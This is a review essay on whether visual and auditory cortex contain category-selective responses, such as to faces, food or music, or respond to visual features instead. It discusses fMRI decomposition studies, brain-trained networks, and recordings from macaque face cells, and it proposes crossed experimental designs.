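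The other two components responded to speech and music, and standard acoustic measures could not account for their responses. All the participants were native English speakers, but the speech component responded at least as strongly to foreign languages as to English, so it does not seem to depend on understanding the words. Listeners had classified 28 of the 30 sounds that produced the strongest responses in the music component as music, and the other two were wind chimes and a ringtone.

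Norman-Haignere and colleagues then tested these two components with new sounds. They cut speech and music into 30-millisecond pieces and rearranged them, which keeps the short-term properties of the sound but destroys its longer structure. The speech component responded less to scrambled speech than to intact speech, and the music component responded less to scrambled music. The responses of the other four components hardly changed.

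The music component would have been hard to find by studying voxels one at a time. In the voxels where it was strongest, it contributed only 49% of the total weight on average, and the pitch component contributed another 20%. The speech component contributed 70% in its own strongest voxels. Even the most music-selective voxels therefore gave a graded response, while the music component responded strongly to music and weakly to almost everything else. Boebinger, Norman-Haignere and colleagues (2021), in *Music-selective neural populations arise without musical training*, later found a very similar component in 10 people with almost no musical training, using 192 sounds.

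The choice of sounds mainly reflected what people often hear, so it depended less on existing theories than the choice of images in the study by Vul and colleagues. But it still limited what the analysis could find. The experimenters left out sounds that listeners could not identify, and every sound came from the same place, so no component could represent location. They included foreign speech to separate the sound of speech from its meaning. Norman-Haignere and colleagues also warn that six is not the true number of dimensions in the auditory cortex, because the number they could detect depends on the scanner's resolution, the noise and the variety of sounds.

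### An unexpected response to food

In *A Highly Selective Response to Food in Human Visual Cortex*, Khosla, Ratan Murty and Kanwisher (2022) applied the same general approach to vision. They used non-negative matrix factorisation to break down the responses in the Natural Scenes Dataset.

The analysis produced components for faces, places, bodies and words without being given these categories. It also produced a component for food, which Khosla and colleagues had not expected. Fang, Khosla and Kanwisher (2024), in *Reassessing the Food Selective Component in Human Visual Cortex*, describe its response as strongly correlated with how prominent food is in the picture. Vul and colleagues could not have found the food or word components, because their images included neither food nor words. In this case, a broader set of images led to a category that most researchers had overlooked.

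Two other groups reported responses to food at about the same time. *Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2023), from one of these groups, identified two food-selective regions consistently across eight people. But all three groups analysed the same scans of those people. Their agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on one method of analysis, but something about the photographs the people viewed could still have produced it. For example, if the photographs tend to show food from close up, a response to nearby objects could look like a response to food.

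*Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex* offers another explanation, that these regions respond to food as one kind of object that people pick up and use. If so, they should also respond to tools. None of the three studies reported a response to tools, although the photographs include scissors and utensils. One of the groups suggested that this was because they had studied the underside of the visual cortex, while the clearest responses to tools are often on the side. Whether a category appears may therefore depend on which part of the brain the researchers analysed.

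### Networks trained only on brain responses

Khosla and colleagues looked for categories in the responses themselves. Khosla and Wehbe instead trained networks from random weights to predict the responses, then examined what the networks had learned. They trained a separate network for each of four regions that localizers had identified in the Natural Scenes Dataset.

These networks were no more accurate than one trained to classify objects, but in three of the four regions they adapted to new people with fewer images. When Khosla and Wehbe refitted only the readout for four new people, 100 images were enough for the brain-trained networks to reach more than 78% of their final accuracy in those regions, compared with 60–67% for the object-trained network. At least some of the features they had learned therefore apply beyond the first four people.

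To describe each voxel, Khosla and Wehbe discarded the part of the readout that specifies which part of the image the voxel is sensitive to. They then applied Network Dissection to 36,500 new photographs of places, which another network had labelled, using the method's usual cut-off of an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.04. If a voxel passed this cut-off for several concepts, they counted only the best match.

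| Region | Category in the localizer | Voxels described | Concepts with high overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusiform face area | faces | 2,721 | head |
| Extrastriate body area | bodies | 12,732 | person, head, skin |
| Visual word form area | words | 1,840 | signboard, head, person |
| Retrosplenial cortex | places | 2,336 | window, wall, glass, building |

In the face area, 2,192 of the 2,721 voxels matched "head" best. The median overlap was 0.125, and some voxels reached 0.20. The best "head" unit in a standard object-trained network reached only 0.15, but that network's training images had no class for people, so this is a fairly weak comparison. Networks with random weights matched concepts such as sky, grass and road, probably because of their colours. Training on the brain responses therefore explains the matches for heads and signboards.

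Many voxels in the word area unexpectedly matched "head". Khosla and Wehbe attribute this to overlap between the word area and the face area, and they checked it against the localizer. In both the word and body areas, voxels that overlapped more with "head" had also responded more strongly to faces in the localizer (correlation about 0.6 to 0.7). This is some of the best evidence in the study, because the localizer used different pictures and measured the brain directly.

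Khosla and Wehbe also synthesised preferred images by gradient ascent. The images for the face area contained large and small circles arranged roughly like a face, and those for the body area contained long curved shapes. The images for the word area contained strokes that resembled parts of letters, and those for the retrosplenial cortex contained shapes like window frames. Khosla and Wehbe shifted, rotated and rescaled the image slightly at every step, although they describe the search as unconstrained. They did not show these images to the participants.

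Khosla and Wehbe also ran photographs of 20 people through each network and trained a simple classifier to identify the person from the predicted responses. The face area's network scored 85%, and the networks for the other regions scored 79–80%. The word area's network was slightly better than the others at identifying letters, and the retrosplenial network was best at classifying room layouts. The body area's network was at least as good as the other three at recognising yoga poses, but worse than an object-trained network. These results fit what researchers already believed about the regions, but the differences are modest. The other three networks' high scores on faces also show that a region doesn't have to prefer faces to contain information about who is in a picture.

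### Training without images of people

Because about half of the training images showed people, Khosla and Wehbe retrained the networks for the face and body areas on the rest.

The face area's network still matched "head" far more often than anything else. The number of voxels that matched it fell from 2,192 to 1,935, and the median overlap fell from about 0.13 to 0.08. The network also predicted real responses to new images slightly better when the images included people. Removing animals as well left only 12,559 training images, but the result was similar.

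The number of matching voxels understates the effect, because it fell by 12% while the median overlap fell by more than a third. Most voxels still counted as matches because even an overlap of 0.08 is twice the cut-off. Part of the drop may also have occurred because the network had only half as many images to learn from. Removing the same number of images at random could separate the two effects.

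The network could have learned about faces from the training images only if some faces were left in by mistake, for instance on posters or toys that annotators had not labelled as people. Khosla and Wehbe suggest that it instead learned shapes that faces share with other things. The preferred images for the face area were now concentric circles, which fits this explanation. If a voxel responds a little to clocks and plates because they contain circles, a network that learns this will predict a stronger response to a face, which contains several circles.

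The experiment is about what a model can infer about an adult brain from that brain's responses to things other than faces. It does not show that a brain could develop a face area without seeing faces. Khosla and Wehbe point out that the responses came from people who had seen faces all their lives.

### Are the essential categories already known?

To avoid relying on the localizer, Khosla and Wehbe also trained one network on the whole higher ventral visual cortex. It reached a median of about 59% of the noise ceiling, compared with about 65% for the separate networks. Its voxels matched heads, signboards, skin and food, and a few matched sky and windows. None matched cars, doors, chairs or any other concept in the dictionary. Khosla and Wehbe conclude that "the essential categories are already known", though elsewhere they present this as a hypothesis that depends on the images, the labels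 and the resolution of fMRI.

The result for places suggests that this analysis could miss a category no one knows about. Scenes were among the three most consistent systems that Vul and colleagues found in the ventral cortex, and localizers find them routinely. But in the network for the whole ventral cortex, the only signs of a response to places are a few voxels for sky and windows. Even these may not reflect such a response, because networks with random weights also produced matches for sky. The analysis probably missed places because its dictionary contains objects, parts and materials but no scenes. If no one had known about the response to places, the analysis would have suggested that the retrosplenial cortex was a region for windows.

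The cut-off also makes it hard to find a response to anything rare or small. Khosla and Wehbe describe calculating the IoU for each photograph and averaging the results. If scissors appear in 2% of the photographs, the IoU is zero in the other 98%, so the average cannot exceed 0.02 even for a perfect scissors detector. The original version of Network Dissection instead adds up the areas over the whole collection, which creates a similar problem. If a voxel marks 1% of all positions, its IoU with a concept that covers less than 0.04% of the pixels must be below 0.04. In photographs of places, most tools are probably too rare, too small or both to reach the cut-off. The same is probably true of eyes, which weakens Khosla and Wehbe's argument that the face area would have matched eyes if it responded to them.

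The analysis is also limited because it describes one voxel at a time. In the auditory cortex, a clear response to music appeared only after Norman-Haignere and colleagues separated the components mixed in each voxel. A visual category whose neurons share voxels with face or body neurons could be hidden in the same way, and would be even harder to find here because each voxel counts towards only one concept. Khosla and Wehbe acknowledge that combinations of voxels may encode categories that single voxels do not.

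The experiment without people answers the objection that a category missing from the training photographs can't be detected. If a network can predict responses to faces without being trained on any, Khosla and Wehbe could detect a missing category by running the network on other pictures, as long as the training photographs contained similar shapes. But those other pictures would have to include the category, and the dictionary would need a word for it.

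The evidence supports the weaker conclusion that, among things that are common in photographs and have an entry in the dictionary, few besides the known categories best describe what any single voxel responds to. This is still informative, because cars and chairs are common and no voxel matched them, but it does not rule out further categories.

### Why other studies report more

van Dyck and Dobs (2026), in *Feature-based principles of category selectivity in human visual cortex*, reached a different conclusion. They presented the work as a poster at the annual meeting of the Vision Sciences Society. It uses scans of three people who viewed images of hundreds of kinds of object from THINGS, a large database of object photographs. van Dyck and Dobs found features that the three brains shared, and scored each category by how strongly it activated the most selective of them. Faces, bodies and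 scenes scored highly, but so did other categories, which they describe as "previously unknown selectivities". Their abstract does not name these categories, so other researchers cannot yet check them.

They also tried to predict each category's score from object dimensions derived from people's behaviour. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system*, which also used THINGS, describes 66 such dimensions that capture how similar people find different objects. A few mostly semantic dimensions explained the scores in the brain, while the scores in artificial networks depended on a larger number of mostly visual ones. This suggests that visual distinctiveness, at least as measured by current networks, does not fully explain which categories stand out in the brain.

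The disagreement with Khosla and Wehbe may arise partly because the two studies measure selectivity differently. The table shows the average responses of three invented voxels.

| | Faces | Hands | Tools | Chairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxel 1 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Voxel 2 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Voxel 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The categories found in the same voxels depend on the rule for counting them and on what the experimenter shows. If each voxel counts only towards its strongest category, as in Khosla and Wehbe's study, faces are the only category found. If a category counts whenever some voxel responds to it at least twice as strongly as to chairs, there are three: faces, hands and tools. Raising the requirement to three times leaves faces and hands. If the experimenter had not shown any faces, the first rule would have given hands instead.

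A threshold can have just as large an effect in real data. When Wasserman and colleagues matched single voxels from the Natural Scenes Dataset to concepts, 42 concepts passed with a required score of 0.5, but only 4 passed with 0.8. Researchers using a score like van Dyck and Dobs's also have to choose a cutoff, because the score ranks every category and some will always come just below faces, bodies and scenes.

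The images also differ. The Natural Scenes Dataset contains cluttered everyday scenes, where some objects are common and others rare. THINGS covers hundreds of kinds of object more evenly, so it is better suited to finding responses to things that are rare in everyday photographs. Objects that usually appear together are also easier to confuse in cluttered scenes, so what looks like a response to one category may depend on its surroundings.

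Some apparently new categories may be subdivisions of old ones. *The position of visual word forms in the anatomical and representational space* reports separate clusters of voxels that responded more to hands than to any other category tested. These voxels also responded fairly strongly to faces and bodies, more than to most kinds of written character or object. A study that treats hands as part of the body would not find a new category in them. Cukur (2016) describes earlier work that found several subdivisions with different preferences within the face area, and voxels in a place area that responded to particular kinds of object. Khosla and Wehbe also found at least two groups of voxels with different response patterns in each of their four regions, but did not investigate how the groups differed.

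In a better test, researchers would choose the candidate categories from one set of scans and then show new pictures of them to other people. They would need to show each category about equally often, in varied settings and alongside objects with similar shapes, and fix the measure and threshold in advance. Vul and colleagues recommended this kind of follow-up for their unexplained system in 2012. It would be just as useful for food, where three analyses agree but use data from the same eight people.

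## Do category-selective units respond to the category or to visual features?

Even if an analysis finds face-selective units without looking for them, the units may respond to something that most faces contain, as the roundness unit does, rather than to faces as such. Researchers have debated this mostly over face cells, neurons in macaque IT that respond more to faces than to other objects. Many face cells cluster in small regions called face patches.

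### Three accounts

If face cells respond to the category, they should respond strongly to any face and weakly to anything else. If they respond to visual features common in faces, such as dark spots on a pale background, they should respond as strongly to an object with those features as to a face, and weakly to a face without them.

Ritchie and colleagues propose a third account, in which this part of the brain represents whatever matters for a given kind of behaviour. The regions known for responding to faces would represent what people need for social interaction. They should also respond, to varying degrees, to bodies, animals and other things that matter socially, and their responses should change with what the viewer is trying to do.

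All three accounts predict a stronger average response to faces than to objects, so finding more face-selective neurons does not help to choose between them, even when the proportion is high. For example, *A tight relationship between BOLD fMRI activation/deactivation and increase/decrease in single neuron* (2025) reports recordings from the fusiform gyrus of two patients. Of the neurons that responded to pictures, 51 of 52 in one patient and 110 of 127 in the other responded differently to faces and objects.

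### Images that drive face cells without looking like faces

Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, used the evolutionary search of Ponce and colleagues to look for images that would make face cells respond strongly without being faces. Their main analysis used 39 images evolved for face cells in four monkeys. Each cell had a selectivity index above 0.5, meaning it responded more than three times as strongly to faces as to objects. They compared the 39 images with 47 evolved for neurons that responded more to objects.

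The evolved images drove the face cells about as strongly as photographs of faces did. One cell fired 26 spikes per second above its resting rate for human faces, 18 for monkey faces and 64 for its evolved images.

Bardon and colleagues then asked people online what they saw. The table shows the results of two of their six experiments.

| Images | "Is there a face in this image?" (yes) | Face-likeness, from 1 to 5 |
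|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 94% | 4.9 |
| Faces redrawn by the image generator | 84% | 3.1 |
| Images evolved for face cells | 19% | 1.6 |
| Images evolved for other neurons | 11% | 1.4 |
| Photographs of objects | 5% | 1.2 |

The redrawn faces show that the generator can produce recognisable faces, so its odd style does not explain the low ratings of the evolved images. In another experiment, people clicked on the mouth in each image. They mostly agreed on its position in photographs of faces, but their clicks were much more scattered in the evolved images. When people could use any one word to describe the images evolved for face cells, they used "monkey" 14% of the time and "face" only 4%.

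These results are strong evidence against the idea that face cells respond only to faces. They also show that photographs alone can be misleading. Across 131 natural images, the average correlation between a neuron's firing rate and how face-like the images were rated was 0.44 for face cells and −0.07 for other neurons. The more face-selective a neuron was, the higher its correlation tended to be, even when the analysis included only photographs of objects. Without the evolved images, one could have concluded that the cells measure how much something looks like a face.

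The raters were human but the neurons were from monkeys, so Bardon and colleagues cannot rule out that the evolved images look more like faces to a monkey. The result is also compatible with the view that some brain regions are specialised for faces. Any face detector has to work from visual features, and a search for the strongest response will tend to find images that fool it, even if its function is to detect faces. Bardon and colleagues agree that the cells' selectivity "might well serve the function of detecting faces", and point out that a study of tuning alone cannot test this.

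### Illusory faces

People often see faces in objects such as handbags and electrical sockets, an illusion called face pareidolia. In *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024) used this illusion to separate responses to the parts of a face from responses to their arrangement. They recorded from 371 sites in central and anterior IT in eight monkeys while showing them 100 pictures of objects with illusory faces and 100 of the same kinds of object without them.

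Sites that preferred real faces also responded more to the illusory faces than to the matching objects. But people's ratings of how easily they could see a face in 200 such pictures explained almost none of the variation in responses (about 0% in central IT and 2% in anterior IT). These results conflict less with the correlation of 0.44 than they seem to, because Bardon and colleagues' images ranged from real faces to plain objects. All of these pictures contained illusory faces, which leaves less variation for the ratings to explain.

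Sharma and colleagues next cut each picture into quarters and rearranged them. This keeps most of the parts but destroys the arrangement of two eyes above a mouth. The average human rating for a subset of 34 pictures fell from 7.2 to 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 10. Among people who said they had never tried to mentally reassemble the pictures, it fell to 0.9, about the same as for objects without an illusory face.

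They also showed the quarters one at a time. The table shows how much of the original difference between illusory faces and matching objects, measured by d′, remained after each change.

| | Central IT | Anterior IT | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quarters rearranged | 37% | 57% | 15% |
| Only the quarters with "eyes" | 75% | 78% | 16% |

The neurons still showed most of the difference when the "eyes" were presented alone, yet these were ordinary parts of objects, such as egg yolks or the holes in a belt, and people rarely saw a face in them. Rearranging the quarters reduced the neurons' preference for illusory faces, but it also affected sites that did not prefer real faces. Losing the face-like arrangement therefore cannot fully explain the reduction, although in central IT the reduction was larger at the face-selective sites.

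These results favour features over the category, with two qualifications. First, nobody knows whether monkeys see illusory faces. Monkeys look at such pictures more than at other objects, but they also like to look at small round things. If they judge faces more by their parts than people do, the neurons' responses may match what the monkeys perceive. Second, the arrangement of features may matter more in real faces. Sharma and colleagues cite conflicting results on this, including a study in which a facial feature had twice as much effect on face cells when it appeared with other features in a face-like arrangement.

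### Predicting the response to faces from the response to objects

In *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific*, Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023) tested face cells with hundreds of objects and found that the cells' graded responses to these objects predicted how strongly each cell preferred faces. If a cell only detected faces, it should not prefer a clock to a chair, and any such preference should be unrelated to how selective it is for faces. Colour and simple shape could not explain the relationship, so a real face cell must be more complicated than the roundness unit.

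Sharma and colleagues applied the same approach to illusory faces. They fitted an encoding model to each site using only its responses to objects without real or illusory faces. The models then predicted how strongly the sites would prefer illusory faces, and these predictions correlated with the recorded preferences at 0.71 in central IT and 0.76 in anterior IT.

The models therefore contain much of the information needed to predict which sites will prefer face-like images. But a correlation does not show that they predict the full size of the preference. Suppose three sites have face selectivities of 1, 2 and 3, and a model predicts 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The correlation is perfect, but the model predicts only a fifth of each site's selectivity. Something specific to faces could account for the rest, as long as it increases every site's preference in the same proportion.

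### A map with few axes

If face cells share features with their neighbours, the location of face patches may reflect a more general arrangement. *A map of object space in primate inferotemporal cortex* (Bao, She and colleagues, 2020) described objects with features from a deep network and studied how macaque IT is organised in relation to them. According to a 2021 summary by the research group BSPL, the study used 51 objects from six categories, each seen from 24 angles. The researchers passed the images through AlexNet, a network trained to classify objects, and used principal component analysis to reduce the activity of a late layer to a few dimensions.

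The two main dimensions run from stubby to spiky and from animate to inanimate. Face patches occupy the stubby, animate part of the map, and regions for bodies and other kinds of object occupy other parts. On this view, the face patches are just the part of the map where faces fall, and have no special status. The map also covers parts of IT for which nobody had found a preferred category.

Two dimensions can explain roughly where a region lies, but not everything its cells respond to. A curled-up cat might have nearly the same position on them as a face. The second dimension also isn't clearly visual, since "animate" describes what something is. AlexNet's training on named classes may also have built categories into its dimensions. Ritchie and colleagues consider the evidence that visual features explain the differences between category-selective regions relatively weak. *The spatial and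 temporal structure of visual object space*, a follow-up project's description on researchportal.be, points out that it is also unclear how well the map applies to people.

### A code that changes during the response

Most of these studies summarise the response to an image as one firing rate. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) instead followed the response in steps of about 20 milliseconds. They recorded from two face patches in three macaques, using up to 2,000 faces and 1,392 objects, and described each image with 60 features from AlexNet. A cell's readout weights for these features define its *axis*, the direction of change in the features that raises its response.

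If a cell uses the same code for everything, fitting its weights to objects or to faces should give the same axis. Shi and colleagues found that the two axes were similar only from about 50 to 100 milliseconds after the image appeared. The face axis then changed within 20 milliseconds, while the object axis stayed the same. The face axis clearly reversed direction in the two main dimensions in 62% of cells in the middle face patch and 57% in the anterior one.

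A hypothetical cell illustrates the effect of such a reversal. Let x be how face-like an image is overall, and y the distance between the eyes. The cell's early response is 2x for all images. Its late response is still 2x for objects, but 12 − x + 3y for faces.

| Image | x | y | Early response | Late response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face 1 | 10 | 1 | 20 | 5 |
| Face 2 | 8 | 3 | 16 | 13 |
| Clock | 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

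The early response separates both faces from the clock. The late response no longer does so reliably, but it separates the two faces from each other better, and in the opposite order. Shi and colleagues think that real face cells similarly shift from detecting faces to telling them apart. When they reconstructed faces from the activity of many cells, the person could be identified more accurately from late responses than from early ones, but with only a few cells, early responses worked better.

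The change is difficult to explain with a single set of features and fixed weights. AlexNet's own units have one axis each, and their axes for faces and objects were correlated, as expected, so the analysis can detect a shared code where there is one. Shi and colleagues also ruled out several simpler explanations, including differences in response strength and in how fine the detail in the images was.

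Shi and colleagues conclude that face cells begin with a general code and switch to one specific to faces, which in their view resolves the debate. They interpret the switch as evidence for a gate, which supporters of specialised face processing had already proposed. With such a gate, the brain first detects whether an image contains a face, and only then analyses its details.

This fits Vinken and colleagues' results better than the two papers' titles suggest. In both studies, a cell's responses to objects are related to its preference for faces over objects. The studies differ on whether the same code also describes how the cell distinguishes one face from another. The switch could also affect how to interpret the evidence from illusory faces, because Sharma and colleagues averaged each response over 150 milliseconds and so combined the early and late phases.

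This does not fully resolve the debate, because it is still unclear what opens the gate. If a particular set of visual features opens it, we have to ask whether the gate, rather than the cell, responds to the category or to features. Shi and colleagues developed a score that measures the switch for a single image. The switch was strong for human and monkey faces, variable for dog faces and weaker for illusory faces, so the gate may respond to features in a graded way. Researchers could calculate the same score for the images that Bardon and colleagues evolved. If those images caused the switch, a face would not be necessary for it.

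Grace Lindsay, a neuroscientist at New York University who did not take part in the study, thinks researchers should abandon the strict idea that a neuron has one fixed response to certain stimuli (*Switching neural code may solve ongoing face recognition debate*, The Transmitter). If she is right, a description of a face cell would need to specify the time as well as the features.

### What matters for behaviour

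Ritchie and colleagues think the choice between categories and features leaves out what vision is for. In their example, a jogger meets a woman walking her dog. To get past, the jogger needs to know where the woman is looking, how firmly she holds the leash and whether the grass is wet. To stop and pet the dog, the jogger needs much of the same information, but the dog's friendliness matters more and the grass matters less. This information does not fall into one category, and its importance depends on the jogger's goal.

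They therefore suggest that the brain represents many dimensions relevant to behaviour over large areas of cortex, with only a few prominent in any one place. In a face area, the prominent dimensions would be ones that matter for social interaction. This could explain why animals and body parts produced strong responses in the face-selective region that Ritchie and colleagues examined, and why regions that respond to food may also respond to tools, since people handle both. But shared visual features could also explain these overlaps, since a spoon and a banana, for example, are both long.

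Evidence from monkeys raised without seeing faces has the same problem. These monkeys do not develop normal face patches, but Ritchie and colleagues point out that they also missed the social interaction that normally goes with seeing faces. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effects of visual experience from those of social interaction. Khosla and Wehbe's network trained without pictures of people cannot separate them either, because it has no behaviour.

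The account's most distinctive prediction is that selectivity should change with the viewer's goal. Ritchie and colleagues cite experiments in which people learned to read "letters" made from pictures of faces or scenes. After training, these pictures produced a greater response in a region already associated with reading. This suggests that how people use an image can affect where the brain responds to it, although learning a new script over many sessions is different from changing goals from one moment to the next.

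Most of the face-cell experiments could not have tested the prediction, because the monkeys only had to keep their eyes on a spot. Shi and colleagues found the switch under these conditions, so it does not require a task that involves faces. That alone does not contradict Ritchie and colleagues, who accept that some things, such as people and animals, may be important for social behaviour whatever the current goal. But the more kinds of relevance the account allows, the harder it is to find evidence against it.

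### Why more photographs may not settle it

Even a large collection of photographs may not separate a feature from a category. Suppose a unit fires 20 spikes for any image with dark spots on a pale background and 2 for any other image. In a collection of 1,000 face images and 1,000 object images, 95% of the faces and 5% of the objects have the spots.

Whether an image has the spots correlates with whether it shows a face at ρ = 0.9. The category alone therefore explains 0.9², or 81%, of the variance in the responses of a unit that responds only to the spots. Of the 2,000 images, only the 50 faces without spots and the 50 objects with them can distinguish this unit from one that responds to faces.

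A researcher could fit a model that includes both the feature and the category. The correlation between them makes the estimate of each effect less certain, and multiplies the variance of that estimate by

1 / (1 − ρ²) = 1 / (1 − 0.81) = 5.3.

The researcher would therefore need about five times as many images to get the same precision as if the feature and category were uncorrelated. The factor is about 50 if ρ is 0.99, and no number of images is enough if ρ is 1.

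The few informative images may also be unusual in other ways. Faces without visible dark spots may be in profile, behind sunglasses or too small to make out, and any of these differences could explain a weak response. The calculation also works only if the researcher has already thought of the spots. If a unit responds to a combination of features that nobody has measured, the researcher will credit the category with any part of the response that it happens to predict.

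### Crossing the feature with the category

A more direct approach is to use equal numbers of four kinds of images: faces with the spots, faces without them, objects with them and objects without them. Each group should contain many different images, matched as closely as possible for size, position and contrast. People who don't know the purpose of the experiment should judge which images show faces.

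The table shows how an idealised unit would respond under each account. The numbers are invented, and those for behaviour assume that the objects have no social importance.

| Account | Face, spots | Face, no spots | Object, spots | Object, no spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category | 20 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Feature | 20 | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| Category and feature add up | 20 | 11 | 11 | 2 |
| Both are necessary | 20 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
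| Behaviour, during a social task | 20 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Behaviour, during another task | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |

In a set of photographs where spots and faces almost always occur together, the first four rows would look nearly the same, because almost all the images would belong to the first and last columns. The middle columns tell them apart. The interaction, which is how much more the spots matter in faces than in objects, separates the third and fourth rows:

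interaction = (face with spots − face without) − (object with spots − object without).

The interaction is 0 if the two effects add up and 18 if both are necessary. Even an interaction of 18 wouldn't prove that the unit responds to the category. If the unit needs spots and an oval outline, and only the faces have oval outlines, it would produce exactly the fourth row. The experimenter would then have to cross the outline with the category as well.

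Testing the behavioural account requires showing the same images in at least two tasks, such as judging where someone is looking and judging whether the picture has a red border. A lower response to faces in the border task would not be enough evidence, because people also pay less attention to faces when they don't need them. A change in how the images rank by response strength would be more informative. For example, a waving hand, which has no facial features, might rank above a face with closed eyes when the viewer has to decide whether someone wants to talk.

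Existing experiments cover parts of this design. The evolved images, the isolated "eyes" of illusory faces and the objects that drive body-selective neurons all count as objects that have the feature, and all produced responses that a pure category account does not predict. Faces without the feature are harder to make, because removing enough of a face that a face cell no longer responds may also stop people from recognising it as a face.

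Shi and colleagues came closest with faces that they had partly covered, mixed with noise or reduced to a few black and white patches. They also showed animal bodies without heads or with the faces hidden. The strength of the response and the change of code gave different answers:

| Images | Average response | Change of code |
|---|---|---|
| Some degraded faces | relatively weak | yes |
| Animal bodies without faces | stronger than for some faces | no |

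These cells seem to respond to features or to context when judged by the strength of their response, but their change of code suggests that they distinguish faces from other things. An experiment that recorded only the average firing rate would have found only the first result.

The strong response to bodies has a precedent in *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* (2020), which describes recordings from two face-selective regions while two monkeys looked at complex natural scenes. The neurons responded to places where a face ought to be, such as above a body, even if something else was there. Experimenters therefore also have to control for everything around an image part. If the face is removed from a picture but the body stays, the resulting "object" image can still make face cells respond.

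### What counts as the category

Even a complete set of results would leave room for disagreement, because the accounts are less distinct than they look in the table. A crossed experiment needs a feature that can occur without the category. Dark spots can occur without a face, but a complicated enough combination of features would occur in every face and in nothing else. A unit that responds to this combination also responds to the category, and no image could show which description is right. The experiment can therefore rule out individual features as the explanation, but not features in general.

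The boundaries of the category are also uncertain. Bardon and colleagues included photographs of dogs among their objects, but 39% of the time, people said these images contained a face. A face cell's response to a dog is therefore an error under one definition of the category and a correct detection under another. The monkeys may draw the boundary somewhere else. Ritchie and colleagues add that researchers define selectivity in many non-equivalent ways, and that much of the evidence for separate face and body areas comes from studies that never compared faces with bodies directly.

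Bardon and colleagues use a strict definition, by which a cell that represents the category should respond only to faces. Few real detectors would meet it, since any detector can make mistakes. On a looser definition, the cell only needs to contribute to recognising faces, possibly by responding to features. A group of cells could also represent the category even if no single cell does. Each cell might respond to a different feature, and only faces would activate all of them together.

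To find out what face cells contribute to perception, researchers have to change the cells' activity and see how perception changes. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which electrical stimulation of face patches distorted how faces looked but not how other objects looked, but Sharma and colleagues cite others in which stimulating face cells also affected the perception of things that were not faces. The choice of objects may matter as much here as it does in a localizer. If face cells contribute to seeing eye-like spots, stimulating the cells might change how a clock or a belt with holes looks but have no effect on how a chair looks.
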